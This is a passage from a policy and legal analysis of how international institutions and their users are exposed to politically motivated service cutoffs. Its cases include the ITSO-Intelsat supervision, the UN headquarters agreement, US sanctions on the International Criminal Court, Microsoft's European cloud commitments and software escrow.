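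ITSO's working group wants a minimum level of funding, multi-year deals, and a way to pay for future disputes. Because the agreement has no real means of enforcement, the group suggests financial penalties for breaking the core principles. It also suggests faster arbitration under a procedure that the International Chamber of Commerce introduced in 2017. None of these changes can go into the agreement itself without the company's consent.

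The director general therefore hopes for more cooperation with SES and less supervision. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) cites Eutelsat, a European satellite company that has amended its agreement with its own supervising body seven times since 2001. Cooperation might well bring in the money, but it would also leave ITSO dependent on the goodwill of the company it supervises. ITSO's own working group concluded from the years with Intelsat that goodwill was not enough.

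### Eutelsat and Serbian television

Public ownership did not rule out political cutoffs either. In late May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Eutelsat stopped carrying the satellite channel of Radio Television of Serbia, the state broadcaster. Eutelsat was still an intergovernmental organisation at the time, and it too had rules on non-discriminatory access.

Eutelsat's own governing bodies, in which NATO countries had great weight, seem to have made the decision, rather than a court or a national regulator. The legal basis is less certain. An unpaid bill or a breach of contract would have been an ordinary reason to end the service, but an objection to Serbian war propaganda would be hard to reconcile with equal access. The timing suggests that the war was the real reason.

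An organisation's immunity from national law protects its users when a single government wants to cut them off, but not when most members do, as in the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's later vote on Russia and Belarus. ITSO has a similar weakness, because its member states decide the conditions under which the director general may start an arbitration. A country that had fallen out with most of them could not count on ITSO to take up its case.

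### What a supervising body needs

A supervisor needs money that the company cannot withhold. ITSO had this until 2013, when the funds set aside for it ran out. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, $60 million is enough to pay out $1.8 million a year indefinitely. That $60 million is 1.2% of what investors paid for Intelsat in 2005. The members could have kept back that much at the transfer in 2001, when the company still needed their approval, but by 2013 they had much less to bargain with.

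Arbitration has to be quick, and the service has to continue until it ends. The target for a ruling under the 2017 procedure is about six months after the first procedural meeting, which is far too long for a country without telephones. Intelsat's duty to use its best efforts during a dispute should therefore become a firm duty to continue service, with a daily penalty paid to the customer if it fails to do so. The customer should also be able to bring the case, as the lifeline contracts allowed.

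If the company becomes insolvent, its public duties need to rank ahead of its other creditors' claims, or lie outside the contracts that a bankrupt company can reject. Licence conditions seem to be the best way to achieve this for the duty to serve. They may protect the duty to pay the supervisor less well, since the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences merely because the company had failed to pay for them. A lien on the satellites, like the one ITSO requested, would be a safer way to secure those payments.

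The supervisor needs an asset that it can take back and that someone else can use at once. An empty orbital position is not enough, but a satellite with its control codes and a second operator on standby might be. The asset must also be beyond the reach of the government most likely to order a cutoff. If the US government told Intelsat to drop a country, ITSO would have to ask the same government to revoke one of the company's licences for obeying that order. Some members have proposed one licensing state for each of ITSO's regions. ITSO's legal adviser found that moving the existing orbital positions to new states would require another treaty amendment, and the last one took almost ten years.

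## Host-state immunities and the neutrality of shared institutions

INTELSAT gave up its immunity from national law when it became a company. Most international institutions still have theirs, usually under a headquarters agreement with their host state. These agreements restrain the host fairly well but offer much less protection against threats from another government, a private supplier or the institution's own members.

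### What a host state promises

A 1947 agreement between the United States and the United Nations governs the UN's headquarters in New York. American officials may not enter the headquarters district on duty without the secretary-general's consent. Federal, state and city authorities may not impede the travel of delegates, UN staff and invited guests to the district, regardless of US relations with their governments. The agreement also has something close to a continuity clause. When the secretary-general asks, the United States must use its powers to keep the district supplied with electricity, water, telephones and other public services, and if supply breaks down it must treat the UN's needs like those of its own essential agencies. Disputes over the agreement go to a panel of three arbitrators.

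The Netherlands made similar promises in 2007 to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The court may hold money and run accounts in any currency, free of Dutch financial controls, so a Dutch minister cannot lawfully freeze its funds. But a private bank in Amsterdam did not sign the agreement and has no duty under it to open or keep an account for the court. An American software company likewise has no duty under the agreement to provide the court with services, and the American government made no promise to the court.

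### The PLO mission in New York

The 1947 headquarters agreement withstood its most serious challenge in 1988. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had run an observer mission to the UN since the General Assembly invited it in 1974. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which banned PLO offices in the United States from 21 March 1988, although the State Department had said that the agreement required the country to let the mission's staff stay.

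The secretary-general asked for arbitration, but the American government did not take part. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate, and on 26 April the judges unanimously answered that it did. They left the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would breach the agreement, but the government still did not appoint an arbitrator.

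By then the Justice Department had asked a federal court in New York to close the mission. On 29 June Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled that the act did not apply to it. A later American statute can override a treaty, but Palmieri held that Congress must make that intention clear. The act named the PLO but mentioned neither the UN mission nor the headquarters agreement, so he read it as not affecting either. The government decided not to appeal.

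The mission stayed open for the 100 days between the act's deadline and the ruling because the government sought a court order before trying to close it by force. The delay therefore hurt the party that wanted the closure, whereas in most of the other cases it hurt the dependent. The PLO also had a separate information office in Washington that no treaty protected. The State Department ordered it to close in 1987, and the courts let the order stand.

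An American judge provided the protection by applying a treaty the United States had signed, and Congress could have removed that protection with a more explicit law. The International Court of Justice's opinion put diplomatic pressure on Washington but did not stop the lawsuit.

### Visas for delegates

The same agreement has given much less protection to people who need a visa to reach the UN. In November 1988, five months after Palmieri's ruling, the United States refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva and heard him there in December.

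In August 2025 the State Department announced it would refuse or revoke visas for Palestinian officials ahead of the Assembly's annual session. The decision kept out the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 others. It exempted the permanent mission in New York, which the 1988 ruling had protected. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on 25 September.

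To justify denying visas to UN delegates, Washington relies on a reservation that Congress attached when it approved the headquarters agreement in 1947. The reservation preserves the right of the United States to protect its security and to control the entry of foreigners outside the headquarters district and its surroundings. The UN does not accept that this overrides the duty to admit delegates. Delegates cannot reach the district without first entering the United States, so a broad reading of the reservation would leave little of that duty. Successive secretaries-general have protested and negotiated rather than force a visa dispute to arbitration, so the question remains unsettled.

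The visa cases also differ from the mission case in procedure. The government had to persuade a judge to close an office, but it can keep out a delegate by leaving a visa application unanswered, and American courts rarely review a refusal. The UN's workable responses have been substitutes, such as meeting in another city or connecting by video. This year the ICC's member states likewise moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026).

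### Sanctions on the court's officials

The United States has never joined the ICC and rejects its power to try Americans or Israelis without their governments' consent. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on people involved in such cases, and the Treasury blacklisted the prosecutor, Karim Khan.

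Legal 500's *U.S. Sanctions The International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) lists the sanctions that followed. The State Department added four judges in June 2025, two more judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, three Palestinian human rights groups in September and more individuals in December. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, who is named in *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026), published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. By October the State Department counted 17 people under sanctions, including half of the court's sitting judges.

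After his listing, Khan lost access to his Microsoft email. The Associated Press reported this in 2025 and again in Quell (2026), *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*. Microsoft denied ever suspending its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft also acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during a process that ended with Khan losing access. Neither side has publicly settled who switched off the account and at whose insistence. The answer makes no difference to the headquarters agreement, since the Netherlands had done nothing to Khan's email and had promised nothing about it. Microsoft has since written continuity promises into contracts with European governments.

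The loss of banking was less ambiguous. Quell reports that Khan's bank accounts were frozen. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The French judge Nicolas Guillou cannot use Visa or Mastercard, or order goods online if an American intermediary is involved. Agence Europe's *European Ministers reaffirm their support for ICC judges targeted by US sanctions* reports that he and a Slovenian colleague, Beti Hohler, described their daily lives to EU justice ministers in March 2026. The judges' immunity from Dutch courts for their official acts does not prevent a Dutch card issuer from cancelling their cards.

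European law has since restored part of what they lost. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Jenec* that a foreign sanctions listing does not by itself justify an automatic refusal to open a basic payment account. CCBE (2026), the association of Europe's bars and law societies, reads the judgment as a warning against over-compliance. The ruling rests on an EU consumer right, so it helps a judge who needs an account to receive a salary but not the judge's court, which is not a consumer. A basic account also comes without a credit card or access to American payment systems.

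### The listing of the whole court

Until October 2026 the sanctions covered people and some outside organisations but not the International Criminal Court itself. Opinio Juris' *US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2025) explained that the United States does not recognise the court, and doubted that it could sanction something that did not legally exist for it. The article said a new order would probably be necessary, but on 9 October 2026 the State Department listed the court under the existing order. The formal obstacle in US law had therefore delayed the listing by twenty months at most, and perhaps not at all.

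The listing freezes the court's property in American hands and forbids Americans to pay or supply the court or receive anything from it. Foreign companies are also at risk if they route a forbidden payment through an American bank or give the court material support. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would continue to dismantle the court "piece by piece", according to the AFP report *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

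The Treasury issued four general licences on the same day, which exempt some dealings. They decide what the court has lost so far:

| Licence | What it allows | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Member states' contributions, salaries, health insurance, rent, utilities, routine commercial services | 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Telecommunications, office and payroll software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services | None stated |
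| 15 | Pension payments | None stated |
| 16 | Care and custody of nine named detainees, including the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte | None stated |

The sanctions have applied since October, although some reports describe them as starting in April. Licence 13 suspends most of their effect for 180 days. Permission for the payments that keep the building open and the staff employed will expire on 7 April. None of the licences covers the people who were already on the sanctions list, so an American company may host the court's files but may not provide services to its president.

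The open-ended software licence is the more surprising one, because Europeans had worried most about cloud services since Khan lost his email. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, sees it as an American attempt to avoid strengthening the European campaign for independent technology, and calls it a win for the American technology industry. If he is right, the court's readiness to leave American suppliers made a software cutoff less attractive, which fits the earlier model of the cutter's gain. The Treasury can still withdraw the licence at any time.

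Licence 13 gives the United States a way to bargain. The State Department has said that it may adjust the period if member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum that would let Washington decide whom the court can prosecute. It cites press reports that some members were considering limits on the court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member countries, or an exemption for heads of state. A formal amendment could not take effect by April. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, an amendment would bind all members only a year after seven-eighths of them (110 of 125) had ratified it. Members can promise changes sooner, and the Treasury can renew the licence for a few months at a time while it waits for a formal amendment.

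### What the court and the Netherlands did

The court began to replace its suppliers well before the listing. During 2026 it moved from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source German alternative. It also arranged emergency cover for health insurance and banking, and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which reports an interview with the deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan. Quell adds that the new insurers and financial firms have no business in the United States. Such companies have far less to lose from American penalties, so choosing them probably protects the court better than any clause it could have obtained from a larger firm.

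Banking remains the weak point. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, said it had stopped depending on the dollar and on American banks, and had cut its partner banks to a few that will process payments without links to the United States (UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*). These banks can leave too, and losing even one would matter a great deal because there are so few. The Netherlands' largest banks are poor replacements because, according to the Atlantic Council, ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO are deeply integrated into the American financial system.

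The host state has kept its side of the agreement. According to Quell, American officials told Dutch counterparts in September that sanctions were coming and encouraged the Netherlands to leave the court, which it did not do. Dutch officials looked for ways to keep paying staff and protected witnesses and keep the detention centre secure. They also hoped for a six-month grace period, which licence 13 roughly provides. These measures go beyond what the treaty clearly requires, but they depend on finding a bank that will send the money.

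The government has also started to reduce its own exposure. Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* describes a new working environment for Dutch civil servants built on open-source software. Eight municipalities are testing it, and the first stable version is due at the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after Khan lost his email. An institution that starts on a substitute only after a cutoff cannot expect six months to be enough.

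### Whether to activate the Blocking Statute

The European Commission could add the American order to the list of foreign laws that European firms may not obey. *When dependencies are weaponized*, an appeal by the political party Volt Europa, urges the Commission and the Council to do so immediately. In May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would "continue to assess concrete measures" but named none (Eunews (2026)). After the October listing, the Union said it deeply regretted the sanctions and welcomed Washington's readiness to talk, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026).

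*EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (News, 2026) reports that on 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again declined to say whether the Commission would use the statute. He spoke of a window for dialogue and of preparing for all scenarios, and pointed to a recent notice in which the Commission tells European firms serving the court that they should continue.

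Zavala Giler had asked for such official guidance in October. It may help a small supplier whose lawyers were unsure what the Union expected. But a notice does not penalize a firm that stops or compensate one that continues and ends up on the American list.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Belgium have called for the statute's use. In November the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to update and activate it, and 56 members wrote to the Commission's president with the same request (Europinione's *Eurocamera chiede azione per salvaguardare la Giustizia internazionale* (2026)). The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) argues that the grace period should be used to protect the court. The coalition says that without a ban, fear of American penalties will keep civil society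 groups from filing briefs, supplying evidence and representing victims.

The statute would also give the court a legal claim, which it now lacks, against a European supplier that drops it because of the sanctions. In 2019 the district court in The Hague used the statute to make Exact keep serving a customer with business in Cuba, and it could do the same for an institution in the same city.

Quell questions whether the statute can protect the court at all, because the court is an international body and not a European one. This problem seems more serious for compensation than for the ban, because the ban applies to the supplier. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, relied on the ban against Telekom in Hamburg.

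The case against activation is that firms might not comply. *A Shield with Gaps*, from the TRT World Research Centre, the research arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, argues that the Union cannot make its companies value European law above access to American markets, so the statute might be largely symbolic. The Atlantic Council notes that Dutch banks with operations in the United States would remain subject to American law there. A bank can also often get around a ban by finding a commercial reason to close the account.

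The members of Parliament unintentionally gave the sceptics some evidence. Their letter cites Italian cases in which Cuban doctors working in the public health service had their accounts blocked, even though the American embargo laws on Cuba have been on the European list since 1996.

Diplomats also object that activating the statute now might lead Washington to end licence 13 early, and the court would lose time it needs to move its banking. This argument weakens as April approaches, because adding a law to the list also takes time. With the usual two months for objections, the Commission would have to act by about 6 February for the ban to apply when the licence ends. If Parliament or the Council had taken the four extra months available, even a listing adopted on 9 October would have taken effect two days too late. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission in early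 November to act before the licence expires.

The statute would probably most help the suppliers that the court has already chosen, which have little American business and are willing to serve it. It would reassure their managers and make it harder for a new owner to drop the court, but it would do little to bring ING or Mastercard back. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* reports that on 2 December, Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights proposed a way to make payments without commercial banks. They suggested that the court open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to do banking business with international organisations. They also want publicly owned banks with little exposure to the United States to serve sanctioned officials.

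A central bank account looks like the better guarantee of the two. The European Central Bank has no American customers to lose, and sanctions on it would disrupt the dollar markets that the United States relies on. The account would still need approval from the bank's governors, and salaries would have to reach employees' accounts elsewhere.

### When the institution decides

Immunity from the host state protects an institution's freedom to make its own decisions. It does not help a member that the other members want to exclude, and may leave that member worse off, because national courts usually cannot review the decision. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several shared institutions had to decide whether to keep serving Russia, and their rules led to different results.

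The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel holds deposits for central banks and hosts their meetings. Its founding treaty protects its assets and its customers' deposits from seizure, in peace and in war, and an agreement with Switzerland gives it further immunities in Basel. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had no power to impose them on the BIS. In March 2022 the BIS nonetheless suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services and meetings, and said it would not be a way around sanctions.

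The BIS published no vote. Its board of directors, on which Russia had no seat, sets policy by majority. The statutes require the bank's operations to conform to the monetary policy of the central banks concerned, and the BIS must give those central banks a chance to object before it deals in their currencies. The central banks behind the dollar and the euro could therefore have stopped much of Russia's business there even if the board had wanted to continue. Russia kept its shares in the bank, but the immunity of its deposits against governments did not entitle it to use those deposits.

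CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, took longer to end cooperation with Russia. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, but Russia was only an observer and had none. The Council suspended its observer status in March 2022 and announced in June that it intended to end cooperation. It let the existing five-year agreement expire instead of breaking it. The agreement would have renewed automatically unless one side gave notice, so the Council voted in December 2023 not to renew it, and it ended on 30 November 2024. Hundreds of scientists attached to Russian institutes had to find another employer or stop work at CERN, but the Council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental centre near Moscow.

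Russia's physicists thus had nearly two and a half years' warning, far more than most users get before a cutoff, because the contract had a fixed term and the Council was willing to respect it. Automatic renewal had looked like a promise of continuity, but it also gave the members a date on which they could leave without breaching the contract.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, kept Russia as a member. The other members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. ITER's 2006 founding agreement lets a member withdraw after ten years but has no clause for expelling one, and the project's council needs unanimity for its most important decisions. Any change to the agreement would have needed Russia's consent. Expulsion would also have been expensive, since each member builds different parts of the machine. In late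 2022, Russia shipped a magnet coil nine metres across from Saint Petersburg to France. It is hard to say whether the lack of an expulsion clause or the reliance on Russian parts mattered more, but together they gave the other members little reason to try to expel Russia.

The last case depended on whether the institution had any power to exclude. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the list that tells computers where to find each national internet domain. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to shut down the servers in Russia that hold copies of the list. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that its globally agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative and that taking sides would destroy trust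 in the system. The policies contained no procedure for a vote on the request, so none took place.

ICANN has no immunity from American law, so a US sanctions order would bind it. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran tried to seize its national domain, .ir, but in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to allow it, partly because a transfer would harm the many people who use the domain and had nothing to do with the dispute. That ruling concerned private creditors and would not necessarily restrain a president who ordered a disconnection.

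## Provider promises, escrowed code and fuel reserves

The International Criminal Court's headquarters agreement did not oblige any software company to serve the court, and most users of foreign services have no such agreement. They depend on contracts that the providers usually draft. Since 2025 Microsoft has promised European governments more than its standard terms offer. Customers can also pay a third party to hold a copy of the software, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency holds a reserve of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan.

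### What standard terms allow

Cloud contracts let providers suspend a service. An older edition of Microsoft's online terms lets the company do so when a customer breaks its usage rules, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary". Those terms require reasonable notice unless Microsoft "believes an immediate suspension is required", so Microsoft judges the urgency itself. Under its customer agreement, Microsoft can also check whether buyers of government, academic and non-profit offers still qualify, and "suspend product use if requirements are not met". Providers need such rights to deal with spam, fraud and misuse, but a provider under political pressure can also rely on them, and the customer then has to persuade a court that the stated reason does not apply.

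Most cloud and AI contracts also excuse a provider that stops service to obey the law, and which countries' laws count depends on the wording. In 2017 Lamesa Investments, a Cypriot company, lent 30 million pounds to a British bank later renamed Cynergy. The next year the United States blacklisted Lamesa's ultimate owner, the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. No American law directly forbade a British bank to pay a Cypriot lender in sterling, but Cynergy stopped paying interest because it feared secondary sanctions. The loan agreement excused a missed payment if the bank was complying with a "mandatory provision of law", and in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London held that this covered the American sanctions. A loosely worded clause can therefore protect a provider that gives in to a foreign government's threat.

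Even without such a clause, a court may excuse the provider. Since a 1920 shipping case, English courts have refused to enforce a contractual duty that is illegal in the country where it must be performed. Under that rule, a customer in London could not compel an American company to run servers in Virginia in breach of a US order.

A customer can ask the provider to promise to look for a way around the obstacle, but courts may read the promise narrowly. MUR Shipping, a Dutch company, had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI, whose parent company the United States blacklisted in 2018. The contract required payment in dollars. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of converting them, but MUR refused and suspended shipments. MUR had a duty to make reasonable efforts to overcome such obstacles, but in 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that this did not require it to accept a currency the contract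 did not provide for. The Delhi judge who thought SAP could support Nayara from outside Europe was more generous to the customer. A customer that wants to fall back on another office or a local partner should name it in the contract.

Even a customer that proves a breach will usually recover little. Contracts commonly cap damages at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, and the same clause often excludes lost profits. The firm in the earlier example would lose 360 million euros in a 180-day cutoff. If it pays 3 million a year for the service, it could recover less than 1% of its loss under the cap. Microsoft also warns in its terms that its services are "not designed or intended to support any use in which a service interruption" could cause death or serious injury, so a hospital that depends on them does so largely at its own risk.

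National law can limit these clauses. In Germany, for example, a party cannot exclude liability in advance for its own intentional breach, so a cap may not protect a provider that deliberately cuts off service. But a provider that was obeying a binding order will argue that it was not at fault.

Few customers have the bargaining power to change the terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews. European governments are large enough to be exceptions, and in 2025 they were openly considering alternatives.

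### Microsoft's promise to European governments

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft announced a European Digital Resilience Commitment. It promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such ...", including in court. Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and that it would bind the American parent as well as its subsidiaries. A customer with such a contract would therefore not have to rely on a local sales office that cannot speak for the parent.

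In September 2025 the promise became an appendix to Microsoft's data protection terms, which apply without new negotiation. Microsoft (2026) reissued those terms in November. According to Microsoft, the appendix covers national, federal and regional governments in the European Union, the countries negotiating to join it, the members of the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Vatican. The European Commission is the only international institution covered. The appendix does not cover private companies or the International Criminal Court, the one European institution that the United States has sanctioned.

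The April announcement concerned orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, while the appendix, as Microsoft summarises it, concerns any order to stop serving one of the listed customers. In this respect the appendix is an improvement, because an order against a single ministry is much more likely than one against a continent.

Microsoft has promised to contest an order to cut off service, so it keeps its promise even if it sues and loses. Continuing the service during the lawsuit would often be illegal, and Microsoft has not promised to do so. The customer therefore needs an American judge to suspend the order quickly.

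In September 2020 the US Commerce Department ordered app stores to drop WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and barred American companies from hosting it. American users sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the order just before it took effect because their free speech claim raised serious questions. WeChat kept running, and the next administration withdrew the order. But a ministry in Berlin has no American right to free speech, and judges often defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok, a video service, unless its Chinese owner sold it.

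Microsoft pointed to its record as evidence that it would fight, including four lawsuits against the Obama administration. It also credited its litigation for the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that guarantees its right to object to American demands for European data. The same litigation shows a limit of the promise, because a provider with a good legal argument can still lose if the legislature changes the law. Microsoft had won on appeal against a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. Before the Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which provides that such warrants reach data stored abroad, and the case ended.

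In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that "a binding order from a U.S. court could prevail", according to PPC Land's *microsoft gets eu hall pass despite admitting it cant protect european data*. He was speaking about access to data, but Microsoft would be in the same position if it lost a court challenge to a suspension order. The technology journalist Foley (2025), in *Microsoft*, added that the company's promise is worth little if the American government ignores its own courts.

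No American order has yet tested the commitment. In October 2026 the American lawyer David Newman told journalists at a Microsoft briefing in Dublin that US law contains no standing "kill switch" for technology abroad. He accepted that the government can impose sanctions and export controls, but expected an attempt to use them against American partners to raise questions no court had decided and to end in litigation (Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*). He had an interest in reassuring the audience, but he seems right that these questions are undecided, so nobody can estimate Microsoft's chances in court with much confidence.

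### If Microsoft loses in court

Microsoft's 2025 announcement included a fallback in which European partners would keep the service going with copies of its code from a secure repository in Switzerland. Microsoft would give them the legal rights to use the code. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's software in German data centres. According to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025), the arrangement was made in case of sanctions. Delos gained the right to access and use the necessary code in an emergency, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*.

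The promises differ in whom they help and when they apply:

| Promise | Who benefits | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest the order | Listed governments and the European Commission | An order to stop serving them | In the contract terms since September 2025 |
| Move to Delos | Public bodies and highly regulated customers | A non-European government legally restricts Microsoft, which then stops | Memorandum signed November 2025 |
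| Code in Switzerland | Microsoft's European partners | A court requires Microsoft to suspend services | Still a plan in February 2026 |

The court trigger is poorly suited to sanctions. When the US Treasury blacklists a customer, American companies must stop serving it at once, and no court has to approve the listing. A court would order Microsoft to suspend the service only if Microsoft sued and lost. The Delos wording, which Microsoft published in an overview of its commitments, avoids this problem because it requires only a legal restriction by a non-European government.

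Neither trigger covers a cutoff that Microsoft chooses on its own, whether out of caution or because the customer breached its terms. The triggers would not have helped Nayara either, because its outage followed European sanctions. If the provider and the customer disagree about who switched off an account, as Microsoft and the court did over Karim Khan's email, they may also disagree about whether the trigger was met.

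The Delos arrangement offers affected customers an "option to migrate", but only once Microsoft has stopped serving them. They would then need to get their data out of Microsoft's data centres when an American order might forbid the company to help. It is also unclear how many customers could use the option. Microsoft's overview mentions public bodies and highly regulated companies across Europe, while Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) described an agreement for government clients of Delos, a much smaller group. The overview disclaims all warranties, and a memorandum of understanding often records intentions that the parties have yet to put into a contract.

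The repository has made the least visible progress. In February 2026 Microsoft's Swiss branch still wrote that the company "will store" backup copies there. *One year on*, Microsoft's April 2026 review by Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, reports the contract terms and the Delos partnership but does not mention the repository or any test in which a partner built a working service from the code. Microsoft had also promised that an independent auditor would verify its European commitments, but the review reports no audit findings. It cites a ranking by the market research firm Forrester as external validation.

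Microsoft also gave its European data centres a board of only European nationals, which took office in June 2025. The directors work for an Irish company that owns the data centres, so European courts can give them orders, and a European blocking statute could bind them. But the American parent owns that company and can replace its directors, and the data centres depend on software the parent maintains.

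### How software escrow works

Microsoft's repository resembles software escrow, which specialist firms have sold since the 1980s. A software developer, its customer and an escrow agent sign an agreement, usually alongside the software licence. The developer then deposits the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. The deposit should also contain instructions for turning the code into a working program, a list of components from other companies, and any keys the program needs. The developer has to renew the deposit after each major update, or the customer will receive a program that no longer matches its data.

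The agent then checks the deposit as thoroughly as the customer pays for. The cheapest check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a better one, engineers build the program on a clean machine and compare the result with the version the customer uses. This can reveal a missing library or a step that only one of the developer's employees knows. Reading the code does not replace a test build. Microsoft lets qualified government agencies review its source code at secure centres, including one in Ireland. This may help them find hidden functions, but it does not show that anyone outside the company could run the software.

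If the customer believes a release event has occurred, it notifies the agent, who tells the developer. The developer has a fixed period to object, often about ten working days. If it does not object, the agent hands over the deposit. Otherwise, the agent normally keeps it until an arbitrator or judge decides, which can take many months.

The customer also needs a licence, because the developer still owns the copyright after the release. The agreement has to allow the customer to build and alter the program, and to hire contractors to do so. The customer may need separate permission for components that the developer licensed from others.

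Escrow suits programs that customers run on their own machines. To run a cloud service, the customer also needs its own data, the system's settings and enough servers. Some escrow agents hold passwords to the provider's cloud account so that the customer can take it over, but a sanctions order could close that account too.

### Release events and sanctions orders

Escrow agreements were designed mainly to protect customers whose supplier goes bankrupt. In 1985 an American appeals court let a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, reject a licence it had granted to Lubrizol, and Lubrizol lost its right to the technology. Congress responded in 1988 with a rule that lets licensees keep such rights, including rights under a related escrow agreement. Escrowed code is still typically released when the developer becomes insolvent, goes out of business or fails to maintain the software.

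A provider that obeys a sanctions order is usually solvent and still serving its other customers. The customer it cut off could argue that the provider has failed to maintain the software. But if the main contract excuses a provider that stops service to obey the law, the provider has not breached any duty, and there may be no event that triggers release of the escrowed code. The clause would then prevent the customer from obtaining the code as well as damages.

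A better release event describes what the customer experiences. For example, the agreement could provide for release if the service is unavailable for 72 hours for any reason except non-payment, even if the contract excuses the outage. It could also require the agent to release the deposit after a further five days unless a court in the customer's country forbids it. The developer would then have to go to court to prevent the release, and the deposit would be released if the court did not act in time.

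This wording does not help if the law forbids the agent to act. Under American sanctions rules, an American agent must freeze property in which a blacklisted customer has any interest, including a future or contingent one. The customer's right to receive the code one day may therefore be enough to require a freeze. To release the code, the agent would need a licence from the Treasury, which is part of the government that ordered the cutoff.

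Most of those rules do not apply to a Swiss agent, but some American law does. Software of American origin generally remains subject to US export controls wherever it is, unless the developer has published it. Sending the code from Zurich to a restricted customer could require an American licence, and an agent that sent it without one would risk penalties or the loss of American business. Agents must also obey their own government. Switzerland has adopted most of the European Union's sanctions on Russia since 2022, so a Swiss agent would be a poor choice for a company in Nayara's position.

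The Swiss repository may have another weakness, because Microsoft's announcement did not name an independent custodian. If Microsoft keeps the code itself, an American order that stops the service could also stop the release of the code. The partners would be safer if they already held a current copy when the order arrived, with a licence that took effect automatically.

### Tarapur

India's nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, experienced a cutoff of this kind long before cloud computing. Under an agreement signed in 1963 and meant to last thirty years, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for the station's two American-built reactors, and in return India promised not to use enriched uranium from any other supplier.

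In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 Congress passed a law that, after a transition period, barred nuclear exports to countries such as India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement between the two governments.

In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, unanimously refused to approve more fuel. President Carter overruled it. Congress could have stopped him only if both houses had objected. The House of Representatives did, by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate supported him by 48 to 46. This allowed further exports, but the supply could not last under the new law. In July 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply and the rest of the 1963 agreement would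 stay in place.

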